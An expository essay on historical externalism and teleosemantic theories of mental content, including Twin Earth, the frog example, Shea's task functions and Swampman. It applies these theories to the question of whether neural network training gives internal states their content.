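# Historical externalism, Swampman and whether training history gives AI states their content

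## What content is, and how a history could fix it

Historical externalism is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's past. If the view is right, two creatures could be identical atom for atom and still think different things because their histories differ. On this view, a perfect duplicate with no past, like the "Swampman" Donald Davidson imagined in his 1987 essay *Knowing One's Own Mind*, would have no thoughts at all. Philosophers developed the view with people and animals in mind. It also bears on artificial neural networks, because a network gets its internal settings through long training, but anyone who has the finished settings can copy them without repeating the training.

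### Content and error

Believing that it is raining and hoping that it is raining are different kinds of state, but they share what philosophers call their content (example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*). The content of a state is what the state is about, or what it represents as being so. According to *Duplicating Thoughts* (Ludwig 1996), content settles the conditions under which a thought is true or false, and whether those conditions are met depends on the world. On a bright, cold morning, the belief that today is sunny is true and the belief that today is hot is false, because their contents differ.

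Content sets a standard that a state can fail to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an example: out of the corner of your eye, you see some crumpled paper blowing down the street, and you see it as a cat. Your brain is in a state with the content *cat*, which does not fit the facts. This is called misrepresentation. Many philosophers hold that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent, which is a problem for the proposal that a state is about whatever causes it. Cats cause the state in question, but windblown paper sometimes does too. The proposal therefore implies that the state is about cats-or-paper, so your glimpse of the paper was accurate, and by the same reasoning nobody would ever get anything wrong. A theory of content needs to explain why the state is about cats and not paper, and one place to look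 for an explanation is the past.

A knot in a handkerchief can mean "ring the dentist", but only because the person who tied it decided that it would. Content is derived when a thing has it only because someone with thoughts of their own gave it that content or reads it that way. Road signs and shopping lists also have derived content. The knot-tier's own thought seems to be different, since nobody has to read it for it to be about the dentist. Content of this second kind is original. Philosophers disagree about which states have original content, but most theories of content try to explain it first and derived content afterwards. A computer program can easily produce derived content, since any English sentence on a screen has it for anyone who reads English. It is much harder to say whether a state inside the program has content that does not come from its makers or readers.

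### Surroundings and past

Externalism about content is the view that, for at least some thoughts, a state must stand in the right relation to something outside the thinker to be that very thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this by contrasting mosquito bites with cancer. If a surgeon made a mark on your arm that looked exactly like a mosquito bite under any examination of the skin, it still wouldn't be one, because no mosquito made it. A tumour is a tumour whether radiation or something else caused it. Externalists think at least some thoughts are like the bite in this respect. The thought itself can still be inside the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* cites Davidson's example of sunburn, which must be caused by the sun but is still on the skin.

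The argument that made externalism famous is Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, which appeared first in *Meaning and Reference* (1973) and at greater length in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like ours, down to duplicates of its inhabitants. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is not H₂O. It is another compound, whose long formula Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Take an English speaker of that year, Oscar, and his duplicate on Twin Earth. Both say "water", and everything inside their heads is alike. Yet Oscar's word applies to H₂O and his duplicate's word applies to XYZ, so what is in the head does not by itself settle what a word applies to. Later writers carried the argument over from words to beliefs. Oscar believes that water quenches thirst,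 his duplicate believes this of XYZ, and since different facts would make the two beliefs true, their contents differ. (Human bodies are mostly water, which spoils the duplication a little. The usual practice is to ignore this.)

Many philosophers reject the verdict. Some suggest that XYZ would be another kind of water. Others grant that the twins' beliefs differ in one way but hold that they also share a "narrow" content that is the same on both planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2009 poll in which 51 per cent of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned towards externalism, 20 per cent sided with internalism, which denies it, and the rest gave another answer.

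Oscar both lives among lakes of H₂O and learned his word among them, so the verdict could depend on either fact. Suppose that a spaceship carries him to Twin Earth in his sleep, and that the next morning he points at a lake and says "that's water". If content depends on how he now tends to use the word and on what is now around him, he is arguably right. If it depends on how he learned the word, he is wrong, and will stay wrong at least until he has spent some time there. In Ludwig's terms, synchronic externalism holds that a thinker's dispositions and present environment fix content, while historical externalism brings in the thinker's past relations to an environment.

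Davidson reads Putnam's stories historically, as showing that the "natural history" of how someone learned a word makes a difference to what the word means. Putnam's own text gives this reading some support. It says, roughly, that a liquid counts as water if it is the same liquid as most of what the speaker and the speaker's community have called "water" on other occasions, and those occasions are usually in the past. But Twin Earth doesn't show whether past or present surroundings make the difference, since the two planets differ in their present lakes as well as their past ones. A decisive case would have to vary only the past and keep everything in the present the same, including the surroundings.

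Historical externalism is the view that content depends partly on a system's past, so that present physical duplicates can differ in content. It depends on the past in the way that being a mosquito bite depends on having been caused by a mosquito. A state with the wrong past, or with none, would lack the content, however exactly it matched the original. This is stronger than the claim that the past causes present states, since an internalist can accept that Oscar's schooling caused his beliefs, as radiation causes tumours. An ahistorical theory denies the stronger claim and holds that present organisation, surroundings or use are enough to fix content. Synchronic externalism is therefore ahistorical, although it is a form of externalism.

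### What a heart is for

Davidson looks to the past because of how people learn words. Another reason to do so, which applies to creatures without words, relies on the notion of a function.

Hearts regularly pump blood and make a noise. The noise is useful to doctors, but only the pumping explains why there are hearts. Animals whose hearts pumped well left descendants with hearts like theirs, and the noise came along with the pumping. This is why biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise. In a formula from the 1970s, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Philosophers call functions of this kind etiological, from the Greek word for cause. A thing has an etiological function because some process selected or retained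 things of its type for their past effects.

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defends this turn to history against accounts based only on what a thing can do now. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function. Accounts based on present capacities have trouble explaining this, because the diseased heart lacks that capacity. Her definition also implies that if molecules happened to come together into a double of you, the thing in its chest would have no function, even if it pumped perfectly. Millikan admits that many people find this hard to accept. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't.

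The notion of function is attractive for a theory of content because it supplies a standard that a thing can fail to meet, without anyone having set that standard. In the cat example, suppose your brain has a state whose function is to occur when a cat is there, because the mechanism behind it was retained as a result of the state occurring when cats were there. Windblown paper may also trigger the state, perhaps quite often. But responding to paper is not the state's function, just as thumping is not the heart's function, so the state has misrepresented the paper. Theories that derive content from function in roughly this way are called teleosemantic, and they differ considerably in their details.

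To explain original content, all of these theories need a process that confers functions without relying on anyone's purposes. A laptop's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because its designers meant it to, and a theory that relied on functions like this would be explaining the content of one thing by the content of somebody else's intentions. The process need not be evolution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, several theorists hold that learning and conditioning can also confer functions, within a single lifetime. The training of a neural network is an obvious candidate because it keeps what works, but an awkward one because people start it and decide what counts as working.

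### What training leaves behind

A neural network is a large calculation that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of the dots in a picture or codes for fragments of text, into output numbers. It does this through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. The weights and the architecture, which is the plan of what feeds into what, determine how the network turns inputs into outputs, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one input to the next. The values that the units take on while the network processes a particular input are its activations, and these are temporary. Researchers usually look for representations among the activations. For example, a pattern of activations that appears whenever a text mentions cats would be a candidate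 for a state about cats.

Training typically begins from random weights. Trott's *How a model got its weights* explains this for language models, the networks behind chatbots. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text, and the training procedure compares these probabilities with the fragment that came next. The error is called the loss, and for a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct fragment. If a text runs "I like my coffee with cream and" and the next word is "sugar", a model that gave "sugar" a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.7 (using natural logarithms), and a model that gave it one in a hundred has a loss of about 4.6.

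The usual way to bring the loss down is gradient descent. For each weight the procedure works out the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. Then it changes the weight by this rule:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

or, in symbols, *w*′ = *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η, the learning rate, is a small number that the engineers choose. In words: if raising a weight would raise the loss, lower the weight a little, and if raising it would reduce the loss, raise it a little. The procedure does this to all the weights at once, looks at more examples, and does it again, a great many times over.

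A network with a single weight can show how the rule works. Suppose the network multiplies its input by *w*, its task is to answer 6 when the input is 2, and the loss is the square of the error. If *w* starts at 1, the answer is 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the new weight is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The answer rises to 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. After thirty such steps the weight is 3 to four decimal places. If *w* starts at 5 instead, it falls to 4.2 after the first step and reaches the same value after thirty. A third run with a different task, to answer 3 when the input is 1, would also reach that value, but would need more steps.

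A file that stored this weight to four decimal places would have the same entry after all three runs. A real network's weight file is a much larger table of numbers, with labels for where each belongs in the architecture. It doesn't record the weights' earlier values, the training examples or the order in which they came, so that information is lost unless the engineers saved it elsewhere. Trott points out that most research on language models examines only the final weights, and so reveals little about how a model arrived at them. An investigator can sometimes work back from the weights to the training that caused them, but the one-weight network shows that different causes can leave exactly the same effect.

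If content depends on the past, uncomfortable questions arise about neural networks. One is whether training can give content to a network's states at all, as evolution or learning might give it to an animal's states. Another is whether weight-identical networks, which have the same architecture and exactly the same weights, could differ in content because their pasts differ, even though they compute the same outputs from the same inputs. A historical externalist seems bound to say they could, and many engineers would find that absurd.

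The remaining question is whether a system can know its own past. Davidson noted that neither Oscar nor his duplicate can tell, from anything inside or outside him, which liquid he grew up with, so it can seem that neither knows what he himself thinks. Davidson still believed that people know their own minds. A network may have less evidence about its past than Oscar, who can at least remember learning some of his words.

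## How selection gives a frog's brain states their content

A frog feeds by shooting out its tongue at small, dark things that move past it. Philosophers who explain content by functions often use the frog as an example because the processing between its eye and its tongue seems so simple. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, cites physiological research suggesting that frogs have no central system in which beliefs serve desires. One visual channel guides the frog in catching prey, another steers it around obstacles, and another makes it jump away from looming threats. Damage to the visual system can remove one of these abilities and leave the others intact. The frog is therefore a good test of how far a history of selection can, by itself, give brain states their content.

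### The frog and the pellet

When something small, dark and moving crosses a frog's field of view, the frog's visual system enters a state, R, that triggers a mechanism for turning the head and shooting out the tongue. Where frogs evolved, enough of the small, dark, moving things were edible insects that frogs with this wiring ate better than frogs without it and left more descendants. Today's frogs inherited the wiring. So a full explanation of why a living frog has R, and why R is connected to its tongue, has to mention that R helped the frog's ancestors catch food.

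When a lead pellet flies past the frog, R occurs, and the frog shoots out its tongue and catches the pellet. Nothing in the frog has broken down, since R came about just as it does when a fly goes by. R still seems to be a mistake, and the frog's evolutionary history gives a reason to call it one. Ancestral frogs' snaps at insects helped to preserve the wiring, while their snaps at specks of dirt did not. If R's content is whatever was present on the occasions that helped, then R is about insects, food or something of that kind. A pellet is none of these, so R has misrepresented it.

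A state's content doesn't depend on how often the state is correct. Vervet monkeys in Kenya give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and monkeys that hear the eagle call look up. Papineau imagines that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the eagle calls, though he doesn't claim that they do. Selection could still favour such jumpy monkeys, because missing an eagle can be fatal and a needless glance at the sky does little harm. But looking up only ever saved a monkey when there was a real eagle. If past benefits fix content, the calls are about eagles even if most are false.

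A theory that relies on correlation alone has trouble with a signal like this. Two things correlate if the presence of one changes the probability of the other, so R correlates with flies, specks of dirt and a certain pattern of light on the retina, among other things. Counting all of these as its content would bring back the cats-or-paper problem, and the frog would never err. Picking the strongest correlation doesn't help either, as Shea (2018) explains in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. A brain state usually correlates best with other brain states, and an animal's life may depend on a weak correlation with a predator. Also, a passing bird is always at least as likely to be an eagle or a crow as it is to be an eagle, so choosing content by probability favours "eagle or crow" over "eagle".

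Papineau's earlier chapter *The Teleological Theory of Representation* calls this problem "disjunctivitis". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises the same problem for researchers who infer from similarities between different neural networks' activations that the networks represent a single reality.

### Fly, food or small dark thing

"Insects, or food, or something of that kind" is too loose for a theory of content, and Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that selection history cannot make it more precise. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at flies would then have been just as good for frogs as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so the selection history fits either description of what the mechanism is for. But snapping at the pellet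 is an error if R is about flies, and not if R is about small, dark, moving things. If whether the frog has made an error depends on which description we choose, selection hasn't explained original content.

The difficulty remains even without the unrealistic supposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mechanism helped frogs through a chain of effects. It responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them. Catching them gave the frog nutrients, and the nutrients improved its chances of surviving and breeding. Every link in this chain helped the mechanism get selected, and the main theories differ over which link matters for content.

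Ruth Millikan treats every representation as a message between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. Selection or learning must have shaped the two to work together. She applies the same model to signals between animals, such as the tail splash that sends nearby beavers diving for cover. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that works the tongue. The consumer's function is to supply food, because ancestral tongue mechanisms spread by doing so. On Millikan's theory, R's content is what R had to correspond to, on those past occasions, for the consumer to supply food in the way it historically did. Millikan calls this historical way "Normal", with a capital letter, because it may be far from usual. It is Normal for a sperm to fertilise an egg, although hardly any do. For the tongue to feed the frog, there had to be food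 where it struck, so R means, roughly, that there is frog food here now.

The tongue also needed oxygen and gravity to feed the frog, but R is surely not about those. Several interpreters of Millikan answer that a condition counts only if it is specific to R, and that air and gravity are present whether or not R occurs. Infected flies and flies with a crow beside them are harder to deal with. Past snaps helped only when there was no deadly infection and no crow, so R might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that R could mean this only if the visual system were sensitive to signs of infection and of crows, and there are no such signs for it to detect. This reply moves the question from what the consumer needed to what the producer could detect. A critic may add that a frog's eye can't detect nourishment either, except through size, darkness and movement.

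Papineau's theory is close to Millikan's, but it stops at an earlier link in the chain of effects. A state R prompts a behaviour B, and the consumer that carries out B has the purpose of achieving an end E. R represents C, the condition that ensures that B will achieve E, whatever usually causes R. In the frog, B is the snap, E is a caught insect, and C is the presence of a flying insect in a certain direction.

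Papineau uses the idea of a specific function, which he borrows from Karen Neander, to explain why E is a caught insect and not a full stomach or a brood of tadpoles. A part's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have at the level of analysis where it appears as a single part. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. It also helps to circulate oxygen, but if the oxygen doesn't arrive, the lungs may be at fault. Similarly, if a frog catches a fly and can't swallow it, the fault need not lie in the system that aims the tongue. R belongs to that system and not to a larger one, because we can divide filling the stomach into catching and swallowing without mentioning R. We need to mention R only when we divide catching into its own steps.

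Papineau argued in 2003 that the content of the frog's state was indeterminate, but this reasoning changed his mind. It deals well with the later links in the chain, but less clearly with Fodor's original pair. Papineau excludes "small, black thing" on the ground that a frog gains no advantage from a speck of dirt. But the dirt gives no advantage because it doesn't nourish the frog, and nourishment is one of the later effects that the specific function was supposed to leave out.

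Neander chooses a link at the other end. In her sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something else, and selection can favour a system for its responses. The frog's visual system responded to size, darkness and movement. It never responded to nourishment, or to whether a thing was a fly, because it wasn't sensitive to either, and selection can't favour a system for a sensitivity that it never had. On her theory R therefore means that something small, dark and moving is present. The light that reaches the eye also causes R, so she adds a condition to exclude it. A sensory state R represents C, and not something nearer to the sense organs, if:

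1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. where selection also favoured it for producing R in response to the nearer thing, this was because responding to the nearer thing was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has then represented it correctly, as something small, dark and moving. Error is still possible. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a region of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. The theories can be compared by applying them to particular cases:

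| What passes the frog | Millikan: "frog food" | Papineau: "flying insect" | Neander: "small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nourishing fly | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| A small fly with no food value | error | accurate | accurate |
| A lead pellet | error | error | accurate |
| An experimenter's hand | error | error | error |

Papineau thinks Neander wrongly assumes that nothing in a healthy animal can malfunction merely because its surroundings are unhelpful. Neander defends her account by arguing that scientists who study vision need the kind of contents she proposes. In mainstream theories of perception, the visual system represents the surface features of objects before it represents anything deeper, such as whether they are good to eat.

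Paul Pietroski imagined a species, the kimu, whose only predators, the snorf, hunt them at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu an inner state that red things trigger, along with a liking for red things, so they climb hills in the morning to see the sunrise. The snorf hunt in the valley, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. Neander's theory implies that the state represents red. Millikan accepts that on her theory it represents the absence of snorf, even though a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Papineau accepts this too, if all the state does is keep kimu away from snorf. If their vision also helped them find apples or avoid blood, he thinks the state might well represent red.

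Much depends on what content is supposed to explain. Papineau wants it to explain success. His belief that there are lobsters in a bay explains why he puts his traps there, and its truth explains why he catches lobsters. For that purpose, the natural choice of content is the condition for success. Someone who wants to know how the frog's visual system picks out its targets will prefer Neander's answer. Nicholas Agar combines the candidates into "small, dark, moving frog food", while Daniel Dennett declines to choose and thinks the indeterminacy does no harm. Bergman (2021) compares the indeterminacy to vagueness and argues that it would explain why philosophers still disagree about the frog. The disagreement is over the rule for reading content off a history of selection, not over what the frogs ate, and the history fixes a content only together with such a rule.

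### When learning does the selecting

Frogs may be born with R, but people have to learn concepts such as that of a toothpick. If only the selection of genes could confer functions, most human thoughts would have no content. On Millikan's theory, a new state can derive a function from the mechanism that made it. Human babies, for example, probably have an evolved mechanism for recognising individual people by their faces. When a baby uses it to learn her father's face, the new state has the derived function of keeping track of him, although the mechanism's own function is only to keep track of whichever people the baby meets. Shea objects that much learning is too general for this to work. Someone who hears the song of a loon, a water bird, may learn its pattern by a mechanism whose evolved function is only to find patterns in sounds. That function doesn't determine whether the new state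 is supposed to keep track of loons, of this loon or of a kind of sound.

Fred Dretske proposed that learning could confer functions directly. In his strict sense, one state indicates another only if the other obtains, so nothing can indicate falsely. Error becomes possible when a state has the function of indicating something and fails to do it. Dretske tested the idea on the example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in their home waters leads down to the oxygen-free mud where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up into water with oxygen, which kills them. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen. But their function might equally be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and in that case they worked correctly.

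Dretske concluded in 1986 that a state has determinate content only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing. In such a creature, no fixed list of nearer signs would fit the state's function as well as the distant thing does. Whether this works is controversial. The requirement also seems to rule out misrepresentation in an animal's innate senses. By 1988 Dretske apparently no longer thought that all determinate content required learning, though he still thought that content that explains behaviour did.

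Shea illustrates the 1988 account with an example taken from it. A light indicates that a peanut will be on the right. An animal that reaches right when the light is on gets the peanut, and this reward strengthens its tendency to do so. The light triggers an inner state, and learning has given that state control of the reach because of what the light indicated. The state therefore comes to represent a peanut on the right. If the experimenter later turns on the light but leaves out the peanut, the state misrepresents. The history that determines what the state represents may last an afternoon, and it doesn't depend on why animals evolved the ability to learn.

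Dretske's account of how content explains behaviour covers only learning from the rewards of action, known as instrumental conditioning. Shea extends the approach to other processes that make a system likely to go on producing some outcome. He calls the resulting functions task functions. On the definition in his 2018 book, an output F of a system S, which may be a movement, an action or a consequence of an action, is a task function of S if and only if:

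1. S produces F in response to different kinds of input;
2. S produces F under a range of relevant outside conditions; and
3. at least one of the following is true:
   - (a) producing F has contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems of this kind;
   - (b) producing F has contributed, through learning, to S's disposition to produce it;
   - (c) S is an organism, and producing F has contributed directly to keeping it in existence;
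   - (d) someone intentionally designed S to produce F.

The contributions in (a) to (c) must be systematic, so a lucky accident does not confer a function. Shea includes (d) because designed systems fit the same pattern, but he leaves it out of his explanation of original content because a designer already has thoughts. His remarks about the frog concern the first two conditions, which an automatic response like the tongue snap can in principle satisfy, as long as different inputs trigger it and it achieves its outcome in a range of circumstances.

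Condition 3(b) covers learning from feedback of any sort. If a child learns to clap because it makes a parent smile, the clapping has the function of making the parent smile, whether or not evolution favoured it. A rat that learns to press a lever for an electric current to its brain's reward centres also acquires a task function, though one that is useless for survival. The learning need not resemble natural selection, with variants that compete and copy themselves. Papineau, by contrast, describes learning as a kind of selection among ways of thinking and behaving, and this difference may affect whether network training confers functions.

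For content, Shea requires both a task function and inner states whose relations to the surroundings help to explain how the system performs its task. Correlation can be one of these relations, but the task determines which correlations count. This partly answers the indeterminacy objection, because the word "directly" in (a) and (c) narrows the task. When a monkey reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help it to survive, but only getting the grape does so directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether Shea still inherits the problem of overly specific contents from Millikan and Papineau, since his way of fixing content resembles theirs.

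### Why the past

The case for history so far is that a state can be wrong only if there is a standard it can fail to meet, that a function, unlike correlation, supplies that standard, and that functions come from a history of selection or learning.

The last step is the weakest. Nanay (2014) holds, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Detecting insects would help a living frog but detecting pellets would not, so on a view like this the frog can be wrong about the pellet whatever its ancestors ate. The possibility of error shows that content needs a standard, but does not by itself show that only the past can supply one.

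Shea offers two arguments for basing functions on past benefits. The first is that almost anything an animal does would help it in some circumstances, just as the cartoon character Mr Magoo's blunders turn out well through a series of accidents. A theory based on what would help must therefore specify which circumstances count, and if these are the ones for which the animal evolved, the theory depends on history after all. What helped in the past, by contrast, is already settled. The second argument is that functions should help to explain why a system does what it does. Past benefits can explain this, but future benefits cannot, at least not straightforwardly.

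One of Shea's examples, a simple robot, shows how a system's history can distinguish an error from a change of content. The robot moves along a line. One register, *r*, varies with its distance from the start of the line, and another, *t*, stores a target. The robot computes δ = *t* − *r* and drives its wheels until δ is zero. At first *t* changes at random from time to time, so the robot keeps travelling to new places. There is a charging point at 10 metres. When *t* happens to be 10, the robot arrives there and recharges, and the charging locks *t* at that value. From then on the robot goes to the charging point from wherever it sets out.

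Now suppose a fault adds 3 to *r*, so the robot stops at 7 metres, where *r* reads 10 and δ is zero. Its present workings fit two descriptions. In the first, *r* still represents the distance from the start but is wrong, and the robot has missed its target. In the second, a reading of 10 now represents 7 metres, with which it correlates perfectly, and the robot has successfully reached a new destination. The robot's past favours the first description, because reaching 10 metres fixed its behaviour, and it has never gained anything by stopping at 7. Shea argues that if the same robot had no past, neither description would be better.

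He admits that this relies on an intuition, and that someone could simply define success as reaching whatever place the robot reliably reaches. He avoids that definition because the history explains why the robot reliably goes to one place, while its registers explain how it gets there, and he thinks talk of representation is useful where both explanations are available.

Papineau makes a more modest case. He grants that one could define functions without history, and that an opponent can fairly ask how the past could matter to present patterns of success. Part of his reply is the practical point that investigators can hardly work out what the parts of a complicated system do, or tell their important effects from incidental ones, without asking what they were selected to do. But he calls this "a heuristic rather than a principled point", since an investigator could in principle understand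 such a system from its present workings alone.

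## Swampman, a physical duplicate with no past

Papineau grants that an investigator could in principle understand a creature from its present workings alone. If so, it is hard to see why a creature with the right workings but no past should lack thoughts. Swampman, the duplicate in Davidson's 1987 essay, is such a creature, and philosophers have used him to test history-based theories of content ever since.

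### What happens in the swamp

Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, meets Davidson's friends and greets them in English. He moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles on Davidson's own subject, radical interpretation, which is the study of how someone could work out a stranger's language from scratch. Nobody can tell him from Davidson. Swampman has Davidson's build and surroundings, so this story changes only the past, unlike the Twin Earth story.

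Davidson concluded that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and can't remember the house, because he has never seen it. Davidson denied that Swampman even seems to himself to remember the house, which would arguably be a thought already. Swampman never learned the sound "house" in a context that could give it a meaning, so it has no meaning when he makes it. The same goes for his other words, and Davidson did not see how he could have any thoughts at all.

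The reason lies in Davidson's account of how words and thoughts become connected to things. If only seeing the moon causes someone to accept a sentence, the sentence probably means something like "there's the moon". People can learn the word "moon" without seeing the moon, but Davidson held that all thought and language ultimately depend on some direct causal contact of this kind, which Swampman has not had.

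The story therefore illustrates Davidson's view and is not his evidence for it. He remarked that his case for the role of causal history needs no science fiction. He used Swampman to give a clear example of two people who are physically alike but differ in what they think. In a footnote that is often overlooked in the later debate, he added that he was not suggesting that an accidental or artificial creature could never think, only that Swampman needs time to acquire a causal history.

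### The objection to teleosemantics

Millikan had imagined an accidental double three years earlier and had also denied it beliefs, hopes and fears, but her main reason was that its evolutionary history would be wrong. Swampman lacks both kinds of past, so her theory and others like it seem to imply Davidson's conclusion. Many philosophers found that conclusion incredible and turned the case into an objection to teleosemantics:

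1. When Swampman appears, he is physically just like Davidson a moment earlier, but no process of selection or learning has shaped any part of him.
2. If teleosemantics is true, then in any possible creature a state has content only if a history of selection or learning lies behind it.
3. So if teleosemantics is true, Swampman has no beliefs or desires when he appears.
4. But Swampman does have beliefs and desires when he appears.
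5. So teleosemantics is false.

The argument is valid, and most of the debate has been about premises 2 and 4. Even some teleosemanticists find premise 4 appealing. In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) grants that it would be odd to deny that his own swamp double can represent the wetness of the water it stands in, or the attractions of the dry bank. He is less sure that the double could think about his wife or Nelson's Column, since it has had no contact with either.

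Swampman also raises a moral question. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), Papineau recalls that a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to eat swamp people. Papineau's first thought was that they might be conscious even without beliefs, and that this would be reason enough to spare them. But most people who eat meat think that cows and pigs are conscious too. They think killing people is especially wrong because people make plans and form relationships, which requires states with content. On the teleosemantic view, swamp people lack such states, so they would seem to have the same moral status as cows. Louise Antony also defended swamp people, in her 1996 paper *Equal Rights for Swamp-persons*.

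David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, whose objections Papineau was answering, made a similar point about medicine. Suppose that surgeons can restore a patient's lost beliefs with a silicon implant. By a fluke, molecules in the laboratory form a perfect copy of the implant, and the surgeon uses the copy by mistake. If the copy restores everything the patient could do before, she could not sensibly complain that it lacks a selection history. We seem to care about what a mind can do now, so it is awkward for teleosemantics to identify content with something else.

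### Denying that Swampman thinks

Neander and Millikan both reject premise 4. Neander points out that biologists define a species by descent, so Swampman, who has no parents, isn't human. She adds that philosophers shouldn't change the definition. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, agrees with her about species but asks why anything should depend on how biologists use a word. Thinking normally goes together with an evolutionary past, a past of learning, a certain organisation inside the head and certain interactions with the surroundings. If some of these are missing, perhaps we can decide whether to still call it "thinking", which would make the dispute only verbal.

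Her answer relies on real kinds, which are groups whose members are alike for a reason, so that we can learn about most of them by studying a few. A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, because frogs copy their genes from a common stock and selection removes harmful changes. Human psychology is possible for the same reason. Swampman and Davidson are alike for a different reason, which is that they have the same inner structure. So you and Davidson belong to one real kind, and Davidson and Swampman belong to another, but no real kind includes both you and Swampman unless it includes every physical object. Swamp people have nothing in common except that each happens to match some human, and changing one a molecule at a time could turn it into an elephant or the Eiffel Tower.

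Swampman belongs to no kind, so he is neither tall nor short, and no part of him works well or badly. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, illustrates this with a man who has a heart attack at the moment his swamp double appears. The double grips his chest in the same way, but on the historical account of functions nothing has gone wrong with him, because the thing in his chest was never supposed to pump. Millikan applies the same reasoning to the brain. She argues that if nothing determines whether Swampman is using his brain correctly, he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and therefore doesn't think.

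The argument about kinds doesn't establish this conclusion by itself. Intelligent creatures from another planet would not be human either, and Millikan has no reason to deny that they think, since they would have their own evolutionary history. Her conclusion also depends on the claim that thinking must have a purpose and that only a history can supply one, which her opponents doubt. Lalor quotes an example from Christopher Boorse, who asked in 1976 what we would say if lions turned out to have sprung into existence all at once. Boorse thought we would still say what their organs are for, and would accept that chance had once produced a working design.

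Millikan has a separate argument that does not assume that thinking needs a purpose. Anyone who grants Swampman thoughts has to say what they are about, and the usual suggestion is that they are about whatever he is disposed to respond to and act on. His "wife" thoughts would be about Davidson's wife because seeing her triggers them. But his actual responses are not enough to determine what his thoughts are about. He may mistake her sister for her in the garden and never find out, and he may never come across molybdenum, although he has a copy of Davidson's thought of it. Encounters he could have must therefore count too, but it is hard to say which ones. He could meet his wife in a perfect disguise, visit a testing ground for mechanical rabbits, or move to a planet where the fruit only looks like apples.

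Anyone who says that only normal conditions count must say for whom they are normal. Conditions that are normal for humans won't do, since Swampman isn't human, and they would be too broad even for Davidson, because people differ in what they can recognize. Millikan, for example, can tell beeches from elms at some distance because she has learned to, and plenty of people can't. For Davidson, we might look to the conditions in which he acquired each concept, but Swampman didn't acquire his concepts. Millikan concludes that only history can fix what a thought refers to.

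Millikan argues by elimination here and admits that she is asking her opponents to find the missing principle. This is still her best argument on the point, because insisting that Swampman obviously has thoughts does not answer it.

*On Swampkinds* does little to explain why Swampman seems so obviously to have thoughts. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* offers an explanation, beginning with Dretske's example of a whirlwind that assembles a duplicate of his Toyota. The needle on the duplicate's fuel gauge moves as the tank empties, but nobody built it to show the fuel level, and Dretske expects us to agree that it does not represent the level. On this account, Swampman's brain is like the gauge. Davidson's brain contained a model of his house, whose internal relations matched those of the house and whose job was to match them. Swampman's brain matches the house just as well but has no such job.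 Hikers who find a rock with the same layout as the house could use it as a floor plan, though the rock doesn't represent the house.

This match explains why Swampman finds the kitchen. It also makes it convenient to say that he went there because he believed there was food in it, and *Teleosemantics and Swampman* allows such descriptions as a "pragmatic" kind of content. The paper denies that this is real content, because only convenience favours saying that Swampman has an accurate model of this world rather than a hopelessly inaccurate model of another. The proposal depends on a particular theory of how the cerebral cortex learns, which may be false. A critic can also ask why pragmatic content doesn't count as real content if it explains everything that Swampman does.

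### Whether an imagined case can refute the theory

Papineau's 2001 paper disputes premise 2 rather than premise 4. He distinguishes the role by which we ordinarily pick out beliefs and desires from whatever fills that role. His model is water, which we pick out as the colourless, tasteless, drinkable liquid and which chemists discovered to be H₂O. A traveller dying of thirst would drink from a pool of XYZ, but nobody thinks this refutes the chemists' discovery. Similarly, Papineau takes teleosemantics to claim that states with selection histories fill the belief and desire roles in the actual world. That claim is still true if something else would fill them in a merely possible swamp. On this view, it would be wrong to eat the swamp people because our moral concern is with the role, and their states would fill it.

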